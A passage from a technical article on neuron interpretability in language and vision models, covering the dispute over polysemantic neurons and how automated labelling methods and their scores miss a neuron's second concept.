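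Recursive generalization also risks explaining too much, because a chain of small steps can connect almost any two things. Copies of the network saved during training are better evidence than a plausible story, because they show whether the neuron responded to "diy" before "do it yourself". Cammarata writes that he has now watched neurons grow during training and found the pattern everywhere he has looked.

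### Dogs that face the camera

Cammarata also rejects the original example of superposition, a circuit in InceptionV1 that seemed to spread "car" over a group of dog neurons. The 2020 interpretation was that the network stored "car" there for later neurons to recover, but according to Cammarata, no later neuron reads that combination of dog neurons. He found the circuit in 2019 with Chris Olah, the lead author of *Zoom In*, and knows of no other published example with the same structure.

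In the new interpretation, as described by 高, the supposed dog neurons respond to any symmetrical object facing the camera. The front of a car therefore activates them, and their output feeds both the car circuit and the dog circuit. InceptionV1's training photographs contain far more dogs than cars, so feature visualization of such a neuron tends to produce a dog.

Cammarata's team reinterpreted the cat-and-car neuron, 4e:55, as a detector of V shapes. Its positive pole responds to the pointed face of a fox, to jets of flame and to the front of a car, and its negative pole responds to round things such as balls and wheels. The foxes and flames are useful evidence because they are neither cats nor cars. But a V-shape explanation also has to cover cat legs, which the 2020 account listed among the things that activate this neuron.

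Gurnee and colleagues had already warned that a property spread over several neurons need not be in superposition. A model could represent "living female soccer player" with separate neurons for "living", "female" and "plays soccer". A probe would need all three, although each has a clear meaning. Cammarata interprets the car circuit similarly, with "faces the camera" as one of the features that make up a car seen from the front.

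The neurons for "social security" are harder to explain in this way, because each also fires for many unrelated phrases. But the researchers added the three neurons' activations together themselves, and the fact that the sum works does not show that a later layer of Pythia computes it. Cammarata raised a similar objection to the car circuit, that nothing later in the network used the combination.

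### The neuron that adds "John"

Exemplars show what makes a neuron fire. Shone and Dunlap also examined what a neuron does when it fires. For each token, a language model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, and each layer adds its results to these numbers. A neuron adds its output vector *w*, a list of numbers that is the same for every input, multiplied by its activation. Their companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), calls a neuron a "context-gated steering vector" because the context determines how strongly the neuron acts in the direction set by *w*.

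They interpreted *w* with a tool called the J-lens. Elie explains in *J-space, open models* that a researcher makes a small change to the residual stream at one layer and records how the final layer responds. The average response over many texts gives that layer's typical influence on the output, and the researcher can use it to find which words a particular *w* tends to make more likely.

One example is neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta. It adds the word "John" when a prompt concerns either the password-cracking program John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron has a single function if we judge it by its output, but it looks polysemantic if we judge it by its inputs, because password cracking and the New Testament are unrelated.

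An existing automated description of when this neuron activates does not mention John. A labeller could miss John by looking only at the inputs with the highest positive activations. A neuron in Llama computes two weighted sums of its inputs, the gate and the up value. It passes the gate through a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero, then multiplies the result by the up value. If the up value is −2, a gate of 3 gives an activation of about −5.7, while a gate of −3 gives only about 0.3. When the "John" neuron's gate is positive, its activation is always negative, and it adds a multiple of −*w*. Its highest positive activations therefore come only from inputs that make the gate negative.

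Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. When they tested how facts are stored, they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Information can therefore be spread over many neurons that can still be interpreted individually.

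The "John" neuron's output label, "adds John", does not distinguish prompts about password cracking from prompts about the Gospels, a difference that could matter a great deal to someone monitoring the model for misuse. The label also does not specify which texts make the neuron fire, so an agent that has to predict the neuron's activations still needs to find both situations.

### Why the counts disagree

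| Work | Models | What the researchers examined | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurnee and colleagues | Pythia, up to 6.9 billion parameters | inputs that activate a neuron | many unrelated phrases in early layers; apparently one concept for some neurons in middle layers |
| Cammarata | Qwen3-32B | jobs per pole | one main job for about 90% |
| Shone and Dunlap | language models including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | unrelated concepts that a neuron adds at once | two in about 1% of cases or fewer |

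These results can be compatible because they come from different measures. Suppose a neuron fires weakly for fifty phrases and strongly for one, and always makes the same word more likely. It would be highly polysemantic by the first measure but have one main function by the other two.

The answer therefore depends largely on whether weak activations matter. In Pythia, "social security" often activates its three neurons less than other phrases do, so an audit restricted to the strongest activations would miss the phrase in each neuron and discard the activations that reveal superposition. However, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical follow-up to the essay, reports that neurons have most of their effect when they fire strongly, although it still describes some neurons as genuinely polysemantic. If the finding about strong firing holds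 generally, the weak activations may be real but unimportant.

Counting jobs separately for each pole, positive or negative, also lowers the number. If every neuron used both poles, and each pole independently had a 90% chance of having only one job, then 81% of neurons would have one job on each pole. Each of those neurons would still have two jobs, which can be different concepts, such as V shapes and round things. Shone and Dunlap's measure would not count such a neuron as mixed either, because a neuron cannot be positive and negative at once.

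Finally, people may disagree about what counts as one concept. Cammarata mentions closely related idioms in two languages, which could be one concept or two. Gurnee and colleagues found several neurons that seemed to detect athletes in particular sports. Most turned out to respond to anything associated with the sport, but the hockey neuron seemed to be about Canada. A researcher who saw that neuron fire for both a goalkeeper and a prime minister might count two unrelated concepts instead of one if they missed the connection to Canada.

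The models also differ. Pythia's neurons lack the gate that Llama's have, and its largest version is much smaller than Qwen3-32B. Counting weak and strong activations, both positive and negative, in the early layers of a current model would do more to settle the dispute than another example from either side.

### Replies and tests so far

Prominent researchers were sceptical of Cammarata's essay. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who co-wrote the Pythia study, found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata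 accepts that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. Hilton's objection is compatible with the 90% figure, because someone could correctly label nearly every neuron and still not know how millions of them work together.

The results may also depend on which texts the researchers used. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that people want interpretability mainly for unexpected behaviour, and suggests testing Goodfire's results on jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. A neuron that responds to one thing in ordinary text might also respond to something else in these texts, much as the neuron for paper titles turned out to respond to section headings.

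Other work supports the neuron side. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, had already shown that neurons are as sparse a basis for describing a model's computations as SAE features, so tracing a behaviour does not require more neurons than SAE features. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that superposition probably occurs in the residual stream but not among neurons, because the residual stream has a greater need for compression and superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. Linsefors adds that correcting the resulting errors would probably not be worthwhile, and that a Goodfire method for dividing a network's weights into components yields fewer active components than there are neurons. If this argument is correct, both sides could be partly right, but it does not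 explain the mixed neurons in Pythia's early layers.

No outside group appears to have published a check of Cammarata's 90% figure yet. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested a different claim, about how few neurons a model needs at a time, but announced a follow-up labelling study of the 90% figure.

### A planted pair beside a real neuron

Whichever side is right, a planted function with two concepts differs from a real neuron in several ways.

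| Property | Planted two-concept function | Real neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of each concept | equal by design | often one strong concept and weaker ones |
| Number of concepts | exactly two | unknown in advance; from one to a great many |
| Nameability | each concept starts as a name or short phrase | may be a shape, a grammatical pattern or a chain of associations |
| Dependence on context | usually none | often decisive |
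| Spread over other neurons | none | common |

FIND's two concepts have equal status, so one suitable word is enough to reveal either. In a real neuron, the second concept may produce only weak activations. An agent that looked at the 20 strongest inputs for the neuron that responds to "prime factors" would find German words, and even if it happened to try "prime factors", it might dismiss the lower activation as noise.

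An agent that knows a planted function has two concepts can stop when it has found both, but with a real neuron it doesn't know how many to look for. FIND also pairs concepts at random, so the two are usually unrelated. If Cammarata is right, that is realistic for only a small minority of poles, and a better imitation would be one strong concept with a few weaker, related ones. If the older view holds for early layers, a better imitation there would have dozens of unrelated phrases.

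Planted concepts are also easy to name because the testers chose the name first. Gurnee and colleagues describe a neuron that fires on all passive verbs, but also on neighbouring prepositions and on past participles in one type of clause. No short phrase covers exactly those cases. Even a short label can take years to find, as researchers took six years to propose "V shape" for neuron 4e:55.

Context matters less in FIND because the agent submits isolated words, so "car" gets the same value each time. A single-word test would not work on the neuron that responds to "return" in Go, since the word alone does not identify the language. MAIA's conditional neurons are closer to real neurons, but each has a single main concept. None of the planted neurons responds to two concepts and also requires a particular context for each.

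A planted function is also the only part of the testbed that represents its concept, so a complete description of the function shows how the testbed represents that concept. Real models often use several neurons to represent a concept. When Gurnee and colleagues switched off a French neuron in the smallest Pythia model, the model's average prediction error on French text rose by 8%. In the largest model, which has over 40 times as many neurons, switching off one French neuron raised the error by only 0.2%. An agent could describe that neuron perfectly and still know very little about how the model handles French.

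## How does a single-concept label go wrong on a real neuron?

In 2023, GPT-4 labelled a neuron in the language model GPT-2 XL "days of the week". The neuron does respond to days of the week, but *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) found that it also fires consistently on "Google" and "Facebook" when they follow the word "on". The days that failed to activate it did not follow "on". The label therefore leaves out the websites and includes days that don't activate the neuron.

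### Where the second concept gets lost

Suppose an interpretability agent investigates this neuron. It starts with perhaps 15 exemplars and finds "on Monday", "on Friday" and similar phrases. "Days of the week" fits all of them, as does the less obvious "words that follow 'on'". The agent guesses "days of the week" and tests it with new sentences. Those containing "on Tuesday" and "on Sunday" activate the neuron, and those containing "banana" and "table" don't. Every result agrees with the guess, so the agent returns it as the label.

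The agent could have missed or left out the websites at any of these steps. They may not have been among the exemplars. If one exemplar contained "on Google", the agent might have dismissed it as noise because the other 14 fit a single pattern. Its tests could have revealed the websites only if it had happened to try one after "on". Even if the agent had found both groups, it would still have had to fit them into one short label.

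Testing more days can show that the label is too broad, but finding out whether it is too narrow requires testing inputs outside the label. There are far more of those, and the label doesn't help in choosing which to test.

Some methods discard a neuron's second concept by design. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) describes one for image classifiers. A captioning model describes the images that activate a neuron most, and GPT-3.5 writes five candidate labels for what most of the captions have in common. An image generator then makes ten images for each candidate. The method keeps the candidate whose generated images activate the neuron strongly and resemble the original ones. Even if the five candidates include both of a neuron's concepts, the standard version drops one of them.

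### How many inputs would reveal it?

If a second concept covers a fraction *q* of the inputs an agent might try, then *n* random inputs all miss it with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. For a concept that covers 1% of words, 50 random words all miss it with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.6.

| Share of inputs that belong to the second concept | 15 inputs all miss it | 50 inputs | 300 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
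| 10% | 0.21 | 0.005 | almost 0 |
| 1% | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.05 |
| 0.1% | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.74 |

The same formula applies to exemplars if the researchers draw them at random from the neuron's strong activations. If the second concept makes up 10% of those activations, the chance that none of 15 exemplars shows it is 0.9¹⁵, or about 21%. The chance that exactly one does is about 34%. So more than half the time, the agent sees the second concept in at most one exemplar.

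Most methods label a neuron from its strongest activations instead of a random sample, which can hide even a common concept. Suppose a neuron fires on 1,000 passages about one concept, with activations between 5 and 10, and on 10,000 passages about another, with activations between 2 and 4. The second concept accounts for 91% of the firings, yet the 1,000 strongest passages are all about the first. Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, drew their exemplars from the 50 strongest of 23,000 image-text pairs, or about the top 0.2%, so pairs that activated a neuron more weakly had no influence on its label.

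The agent's own tests are rarely random either. If it spends 40 of its 50 words on close relatives of its first hypothesis, only ten are left to explore with, and the chance of missing a concept that covers 1% of words rises from 0.61 to 0.90. The 40 successful tests may also make the agent more confident, although they carry no information about an unrelated concept. The agents in FIND narrowed their searches in this way, and MAIA sometimes did too.

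Isolated words, such as FIND's agents submit, would never reveal "Google" if the neuron needs "on" in front of it.

### Naming only the strongest or commonest concept

Tigges and colleagues document a neuron for Colorado that has a rare second mode for tornadoes. An agent would probably never come across the second mode, so "Colorado" would look like a complete label. "Colorado" and "tornado" both end in "-ado", which may be why they share a neuron, but someone who had only the label would be unlikely to think of testing "tornado".

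OpenAI had listed neuron 3815 in the last layer of GPT-2 XL as "possibly monosemantic". *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) re-examines it using a wider set of examples, 1,000 passages from the top 1% by activation. The researchers sorted these into groups of similar passages and had a language model label each group. One group seemed to be about quantities and time periods, another about personal experiences and opinions, and a third about the words "a" and "an".

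That is weaker evidence of several concepts than it looks, because the method always forms five groups and labels each one, so it would return five labels for any neuron. Three different labels are a good reason to test the neuron on new inputs, but they don't yet prove that it has three concepts.

### "Patterned items"

When a neuron's exemplars have little in common, a general enough phrase will still fit all of them. Bai and colleagues describe neuron 193 in layer 3 of ResNet-50, an image classifier, as uninterpretable or polysemantic, and their method labelled it "patterned items". Zebras, tiled floors and striped shirts are all patterned items, so few exemplars could contradict the label. But nobody could use the label to predict which of the three would activate the neuron.

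Some neurons in language models have similarly vague labels. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces an existing method's description of neuron 7122 in layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B. According to the description, the neuron activates on "is", "be" and "it" in statements, explanations, descriptions and instructions, which make up a large part of English prose.

The instructions given to the labelling model can encourage overly broad labels. The PRISM researchers tell the model to find the common pattern in a group of texts, to look for overarching concepts and not to quote words from the texts. OpenAI's researchers noticed in 2023 that GPT-4's explanations were often too broad. Huang and colleagues found "related to" in more than 30% of those explanations and asked what a label such as "mentions of pizza and related food items" covers, since it could mean all Italian food or only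 the ingredients of a pizza. With a label this loose, a reader who sees an unexpected activation can decide afterwards that the label covered it.

### Patterns in random sentences

People also see connections that aren't there. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, had annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Some sets contained a neuron's exemplars and others contained random sentences, and the annotators didn't know which were which. A pattern had to cover at least three of the ten. Both annotators found one in 14% of the random sets, and one annotator but not the other found one in a further 38%. At least one person therefore saw a pattern in about half of the random sets. (Some of these patterns may have been genuine, since the ten sentences came from the same dataset and could share a topic by chance.)

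Language models also produce labels when the examples have nothing in common. As a check on PRISM, its developers gave Gemini 1.5 Pro groups of unrelated sentences with randomly placed highlights. The model still labelled them, but these labels predicted the neuron's activations less well than labels for real groups did. An agent that has to return an answer will label almost any 15 exemplars.

It can be hard to tell whether a theme that seems to connect the words a neuron responds to is real. Neuron 12241 in layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B responds to "series", "combo" and "succession". The existing method gave it a single label covering things that people combine or do in sequence. Liu and colleagues used a system that allows several labels, and it produced three: instructions with a fixed order of steps, the word "succession", and "combo" when it refers to Rabadon and Void Staff, two items from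 the video game League of Legends.

The exemplars fit both accounts, because the single label was written to fit them. New inputs could show which account is right. If the neuron really detects things in combination or sequence, it should also respond to "duo", "chain of events" and a combo meal. If it responds to none of these, the label describes a common theme that the neuron doesn't detect.

### One neuron, three datasets

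Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the concept a neuron seems to represent can depend on the dataset used to study it. They recorded the activations of neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, a language model from 2018, on 164,246 questions from Quora. The questions that activated it most strongly were nearly identical in form and asked about the meanings of songs. On passages from Wikipedia, the top sentences instead began with dates and described events such as an air battle in 1940. In a collection of novels, the top sentences described characters taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat.

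A researcher with only one of these datasets would have had no reason to doubt their label. Many other neurons behaved similarly. Across four datasets, the annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

Bolukbasi and colleagues offer an explanation based on where sentences lie in BERT's activation space. Sentences from different datasets occupy different regions, distinct enough that a simple classifier could usually identify which dataset a sentence came from. Within a region, sentences on similar topics lie close together. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be near each other and share a topic, even if the direction doesn't represent that topic.

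Merging the datasets would not necessarily help. The researchers compared the ten highest activations from one dataset with the ten highest from another, and the two ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the rest, all ten from one dataset were higher than all ten from the other, so a merged list of the ten strongest sentences would show only one dataset's pattern. Examining each dataset separately is therefore safer.

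The illusion was just as common for random directions. Both annotators found patterns in 82% of the exemplar sets for random directions and 80% of those for single neurons. So in this part of BERT, a clear pattern among the exemplars is no evidence that a neuron is a natural unit.

This result may not apply to the neurons in the late 2026 dispute. Bolukbasi and colleagues use "neuron" to mean one of the 768 numbers in BERT's output for a whole sentence, whereas Cammarata and Tigges and colleagues studied hidden units inside a layer, which have their own activation function. BERT's output is closer to the residual stream, where Linsefors does expect superposition.

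The practical warning still holds for any kind of neuron. Xu and colleagues drew their exemplars from everyday photographs with detailed descriptions, so if a neuron also responded to computer code or legal language, the exemplars would not have shown it.

### An audit of GPT-4's labels

Huang and colleagues measured how often such failures occur among labels that appear good. They took OpenAI's GPT-4 explanations for GPT-2 XL neurons, kept those that scored at least 0.8 (about 1,700 neurons, or the top 0.6%), and randomly sampled 300 of them.

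For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that the label covers and put each into a sentence. A neuron labelled "colour-related words", for instance, should fire on "magenta". The researchers also searched a large body of text for examples that activated the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the label covered them. They counted any activation above zero as firing.

The neurons fired on 64% of the inputs that their labels covered. The labels covered 50% of the test inputs that made the neurons fire. This second figure depends on how the researchers assembled the test, so it doesn't mean that the labels miss half of all firings in ordinary text. For labels about the form of a word, such as its spelling, the first figure was 78%. Labels with higher original scores were no more accurate.

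In most cases, the missed inputs were unrelated to the label but formed a coherent concept of their own, as one would expect if the neurons were polysemantic and each label named only one concept.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the labels identify neurons that the model uses. Their method, an interchange intervention, replaces a neuron's activation on one input with its activation on another. For example, they gave GPT-2 XL the prompt "The year after 2023 is" but set a neuron to the value it had for "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron represents the year, the model should output 2001.

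They made these swaps for six kinds of concept, including numbers, locations and verbs, on groups of neurons of increasing size. They chose the groups in three ways: by GPT-4's labels, at random, and by how closely the neurons' measured activations followed the concept. On most tasks, choosing by label changed the model's answers no more than choosing at random. Labels did better than random choice only for numbers, and even there they did far worse than measured activations.

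The labels failed to pick out the neurons that affected the answers, even though those neurons existed and could be found using measured activations. In the first layer, the best fifth of the neurons accounted for 80% of the effect.

But the researchers found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the model's answer. This result doesn't count against the labels in the same way, because a concept may be spread over many neurons, as French is in the largest Pythia model.

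### Tests from 2025 and 2026

GPT-2 XL dates from 2019, and newer models write better labels than GPT-4 did, but tests since then have had mixed results. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* tests single labels on randomly chosen neurons. A language model wrote ten texts to fit each label. The score is the probability that one of these texts activates the neuron more than an unrelated text does, so guessing gives 0.5. OpenAI's labels for 60 neurons in GPT-2 XL scored 0.64. Labels from a newer method for 60 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 0.55, which is not clearly better than chance.

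The test may be too harsh. It averages a neuron's activation over a whole text of up to 512 tokens, so a strong response to one word barely raises the average. A correct label for the Colorado neuron could do badly if each text mentioned Colorado only once.

The results from late 2026 are more favourable. Tigges and colleagues had agents describe neurons and tested the descriptions in several ways, including simulating each neuron's activations and composing new inputs for it. They concluded that neurons are predictable from concise descriptions. According to testingthewaters's summary, they also found that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one model raised its prediction error by only 2.9%. Since Huang and colleagues counted every activation above zero, some of the second concepts they found may hardly affect the model's output.

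However, if a concept occurs in one text in a thousand, a model could lose it completely with almost no change in its average error. So a neuron's second concept can matter little on average and still decide what the model does in the few texts where it appears.

Shone and Dunlap ran the closest recent counterpart to the swapping experiments. They selected neurons using exemplars, automated descriptions and the words that each neuron makes more likely. These neurons usually detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but less well than classifiers trained on examples. Adding the neurons' output vectors changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. People can therefore find neurons that affect a model's behaviour. But unlike Huang and colleagues' test, Shone and Dunlap's method did not rely on a label alone, so its success doesn't show that a one-line description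 would have been enough.

### Related concepts get lost too

A single-concept label can fail even when a neuron doesn't respond to unrelated concepts. GPT-4 labelled one GPT-2 XL neuron "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". Huang and colleagues wrote pairs of sentences that differed in one adjective, such as "negligible" and "drastic", and found that the neuron responded about equally to both. It seems to detect how large a change is, but the label covers only small changes. Another neuron whose label was about the word "below" also fired on "above". The researchers examined 100 labels with missed inputs by hand and found that at least six had missed an opposite.

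An agent can easily find opposites once it thinks of trying them. It can also easily find the offshoots that Cammarata attributes to recursive generalization, if it tests the right kind of similarity. "Sunday" is close to "Monday" in meaning, but "Google" is close to "Monday" only in grammar, because both can follow "on", and "tornado" is close to "Colorado" mainly in spelling. An agent that tries only words close in meaning to its first hypothesis will miss both "Google" and "tornado". It would do better to try different nouns in the same sentence, then put the original noun in different sentences, and also to try opposites and similar spellings.

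A label can fail even when a neuron responds to only one concept, because the concept's boundary is unclear. Neuron 12085 in layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B responds to the names of American university towns such as Corvallis, Pullman and Rolla. The existing method's label is close to that description. The system that Liu and colleagues built returned three labels: the word "Rolla", towns known for a particular institution, and any town in the world. Each label after the first includes the one before it, so they are competing guesses about how far a single concept extends. To choose between them, an agent would have to test towns without a university and university towns outside the United States, which it has little reason to do if its exemplars all fit its first label.

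## Would the usual scores notice a label that misses half of a neuron?

Suppose a neuron fires equally often for road transport and for winter sports, and an agent labels it "road transport". The label has a precision of 100%, because every input it covers makes the neuron fire. Its recall is 50%, because the label is too narrow and covers only half of the inputs that make the neuron fire. A label that is too broad lowers precision instead.

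EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open-source interpretability tools, illustrates both errors with a feature that is active on the word "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" has high recall but low precision, because "stop" also occurs elsewhere. The label "'stop' after 'don't'" has high precision but low recall, because it misses "stop" after "won't".

### Two-thirds on FIND

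In FIND, an evaluator reads the label and picks the matching word out of three. With the label "road transport", a perfect evaluator would get every test about road transport right. When the correct answer is a word such as "skiing", the label is no help, so the evaluator has to guess and is right a third of the time. If half of the tests are about each concept, the expected score is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1/3 = 0.67

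This is exactly halfway between guessing and a perfect score. Schwettmann and colleagues do not say how they divide the ten tests between the two concepts, and an uneven division would change the result. With seven tests about road transport, the half-label would score 0.8 on average. Even with five tests on each concept, the evaluator has a 21% chance of guessing at least three of the winter sports tests correctly, which would also bring the score to 0.8 or more. In their examples, Schwettmann and colleagues mark any score above chance as a success, so the half-label would easily count as one.

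When one of FIND's relation functions has an exception, only two of its ten tests come from that exception, so missing it should lower the score by about 0.13. GPT-4's scores did not show even that small loss. Schwettmann and colleagues suggest adding more tests from the exception. For two-concept functions, testers could instead report a separate score for each concept, since they know both. The label that covers only road transport would then score 1 on that concept and 0.33 on winter sports.

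Asking a language model to compare the label with the official description is not a reliable alternative. When Schwettmann and colleagues tried this, GPT-4 rated "maps countries to capitals" as highly similar to the same description with an exception for South America.

### Predicting the neuron's activations

Real neurons have no official description, so testers compare the label with the neuron's activations. OpenAI introduced a way to do this in its 2023 work on GPT-2, and many later researchers adopted it. *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024), describes the procedure. OpenAI's researchers ran GPT-2 on 50,000 pieces of text and showed GPT-4 the 20 that activated a neuron most, and GPT-4 wrote a short explanation. Another copy of GPT-4, the simulator, then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token of some text. The score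 is the correlation between the predicted and real activations, so 1 is perfect and 0 means the predictions are useless.

We can work out what the half-label would score if the neuron is always either on (1) or off (0). Let *p*A be the share of tokens about road transport and *p*B the share about winter sports, with no overlap, so that the neuron is on for a share *p* = *p*A + *p*B. A perfect simulator that has only the half-label predicts 1 for road transport and 0 for everything else. The correlation is the covariance of the two divided by the square root of the product of their variances:

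- covariance: *p*A − *p* × *p*A = *p*A(1 − *p*)
- variance of the neuron: *p*(1 − *p*)
- variance of the prediction: *p*A(1 − *p*A)

This gives

r = √( *p*A(1 − *p*) / (*p*(1 − *p*A)) )

If each concept makes up 1% of tokens, the correlation is 0.70. If the neuron still fires on 2% of tokens but road transport accounts for 80% of them, the correlation rises to 0.89. When both concepts are rare, the correlation is close to the square root of the recall, so it falls slowly as a label misses more.

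A score of 0.70 would have ranked high among OpenAI's results. Fewer than one in a hundred of its explanations reached 0.8, and the average in layer 10 was only 0.147, according to Atkinson and Feucht, even on text chosen partly because it activated the neurons strongly. The share of a neuron's variance that a label explains is the square of the correlation, so the half-label explains 49%. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, only 1.7% of OpenAI's explanations captured more than half of the variance. A label that missed half of a neuron's firings could therefore have come close to the best 2%, and one that missed a fifth of them could have passed 0.8.

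The correlation hardly falls if the second concept activates the neuron more weakly. Suppose both concepts are equally common, but the neuron's activation is 10 for road transport and 2 for winter sports. The label "road transport" then scores 0.98, although it misses half of the firings. Whether this is a fault in the score depends on whether weak activations matter, which is disputed as of late 2026.

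OpenAI also tried a more demanding test, ablation scoring. The researchers replaced the neuron's activations with the simulated ones and compared the resulting change in the model's predictions with the change caused by substituting the neuron's average activation. If the change in predictions grows with the square of the error in the activation, the half-label would score about 0.5. Ablation scoring takes a lot of compute, so the researchers mostly relied on correlation.

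### A sample that favours vague labels

Because neurons fire rarely, a small random sample of text may contain few firings or none. OpenAI therefore also calculated scores on a mixture of strongly activating and random text, called top-and-random sampling. According to Atkinson and Feucht, OpenAI also used the mixture because a polysemantic neuron may have no simple explanation, and it wanted to know how well its method would work if polysemanticity were solved. The scoring was therefore designed to tolerate some missing concepts.

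The mixture does not always raise the half-label's score. If half of the sample is strong activations, split equally between the two concepts, the label scores 0.57, lower than on random text. But if winter sports activate the neuron more weakly than road transport, the strong examples may all be about road transport, and the label then scores close to 1.

Top-and-random sampling is much worse at exposing a vague label. Suppose a rival label, "travel and outdoor activities", covers 10% of all text, including the 2% that makes the neuron fire. When this label predicts that the neuron will fire, it is wrong four times out of five. On random text it scores 0.43, well below the half-label's 0.70. On the mixed sample it scores 0.92, well above the half-label's 0.57, so anyone choosing by score would keep the vague label. Its score rises because much more of the mixed sample is text that activates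 the neuron.

This may help explain why, in the audit by Huang and colleagues, neurons with highly rated labels fired on only 64% of the inputs that the labels covered. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) compare 18 scores in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* and attribute the discrepancy to the sampling.

### Detection and fuzzing

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduces cheaper tests for the labels of SAE features. The tests work equally well for neurons. In detection, a language model reads the label and several short texts and decides which texts activate the feature. In fuzzing, some words in each text are marked, and the model decides whether those are the words that activate the feature. With Llama 70B as the scorer, the paper estimates that detection costs about $590 per 100,000 features and simulation at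 least $3,600. The saving makes it easier to test each label on more inputs.

They used 100 activating and 100 non-activating texts for each feature. They divided the feature's activations into ten equal groups by strength and took ten activating texts from each. On such a test, a perfect scorer with the label "road transport" would get all 100 non-activating texts right but only 50 of the activating ones, for an accuracy of 0.75. Fuzzing would give the same result. If the test used only the strongest activations, and these were all about road transport, the accuracy would be 1.

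Paulo and colleagues found a real feature that behaves much like this. When the labelling model was given only the strongest examples, its label described the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects. When it was given examples of every strength, its label also included "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy". The narrow label had a detection accuracy of 0.74 and the wider one 0.93, but the narrow label would have looked fine if it had been tested only on the strongest examples.

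Showing the labelling model a wider range of examples can also make the label worse. Another feature's strongest examples were about food, often leftovers, and a label based on them scored 0.89. A label based on examples of every strength vaguely described prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity, and scored 0.54, barely better than guessing.

The wider sample lowers the half-label's score to 0.75, but that would not look suspicious. A label that missed half of a feature's firings would have scored about average in one of Paulo and colleagues' experiments, where the median accuracy was 0.74 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing.

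Comparing the two tests can reveal a different problem. One label, about verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing but only 0.43 on detection. The marked words, such as "is", fitted the label, but the label was too vague about the sentences in which they activate the feature.

Neither test penalizes vague labels much when the non-activating texts are random. The label "travel and outdoor activities" would wrongly match about 8 of the 100 non-activating texts and still score 0.96. Random texts also rarely contain the word "stop", so they can't show whether a feature activates on "stop" alone or only on "don't stop". Paulo and colleagues suggest choosing harder non-activating texts, such as ones that activate a similar feature.

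### Inputs written from the label

MAIA's test on real neurons uses images generated from prompts based on the label. For "road transport", these might show lorries and buses, which would all activate the neuron. The comparison images might show a bowl of fruit or an empty room, which would not. The difference in activation would be large, just as it would be for a neuron that responded only to road transport.

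A label that misses half of the neuron can even score higher than the complete one. If the neuron's activation is 10 for road transport and 4 for winter sports, images for "road transport" average 10, while an even mix of images for "road transport or winter sports" averages 7.

The MAIA paper pools the prompts for competing labels, which offers some protection against incomplete labels, but only if somebody has already found the second concept. If a human expert's label had mentioned winter sports, the pool would include pictures of skiers, and GPT-4 might have placed them among the images that fit "road transport" least. The neuron would fire on those images, so the difference in activation between the best-fitting and worst-fitting images would shrink.

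Oikarinen and colleagues explain why tests with generated inputs tend to have this weakness. Testers often compare the generated inputs with an ordinary dataset, which may contain some unlabelled pictures of lorries. They therefore need a score that changes little when a few inputs with the concept are in the wrong group, but this tolerance means the score also fails to reveal a second concept that the neuron responds to.

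The table gives the expected scores for an on-off neuron that fires on 2% of inputs. These scores hold if the evaluators and simulators make no mistakes and each concept's share of the activating test inputs matches its share of the neuron's firings. A complete label would score 1 in every row.

| Score | "Road transport", half of firings | "Road transport", 80% of firings | "Travel and outdoor activities" |
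|---|---|---|---|
| FIND's choice of three | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Simulation, random text | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.43 |
| Simulation, top-and-random | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Detection | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Generated inputs (difference in activation) | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.20 |

Simulation on random text is the only one of these methods that clearly penalises both the half-label and the vague label. Scoring on generated inputs measures almost only precision. The other three methods are sensitive mainly to recall, and only if the test inputs include the second concept.

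### Deleting half of the correct answer

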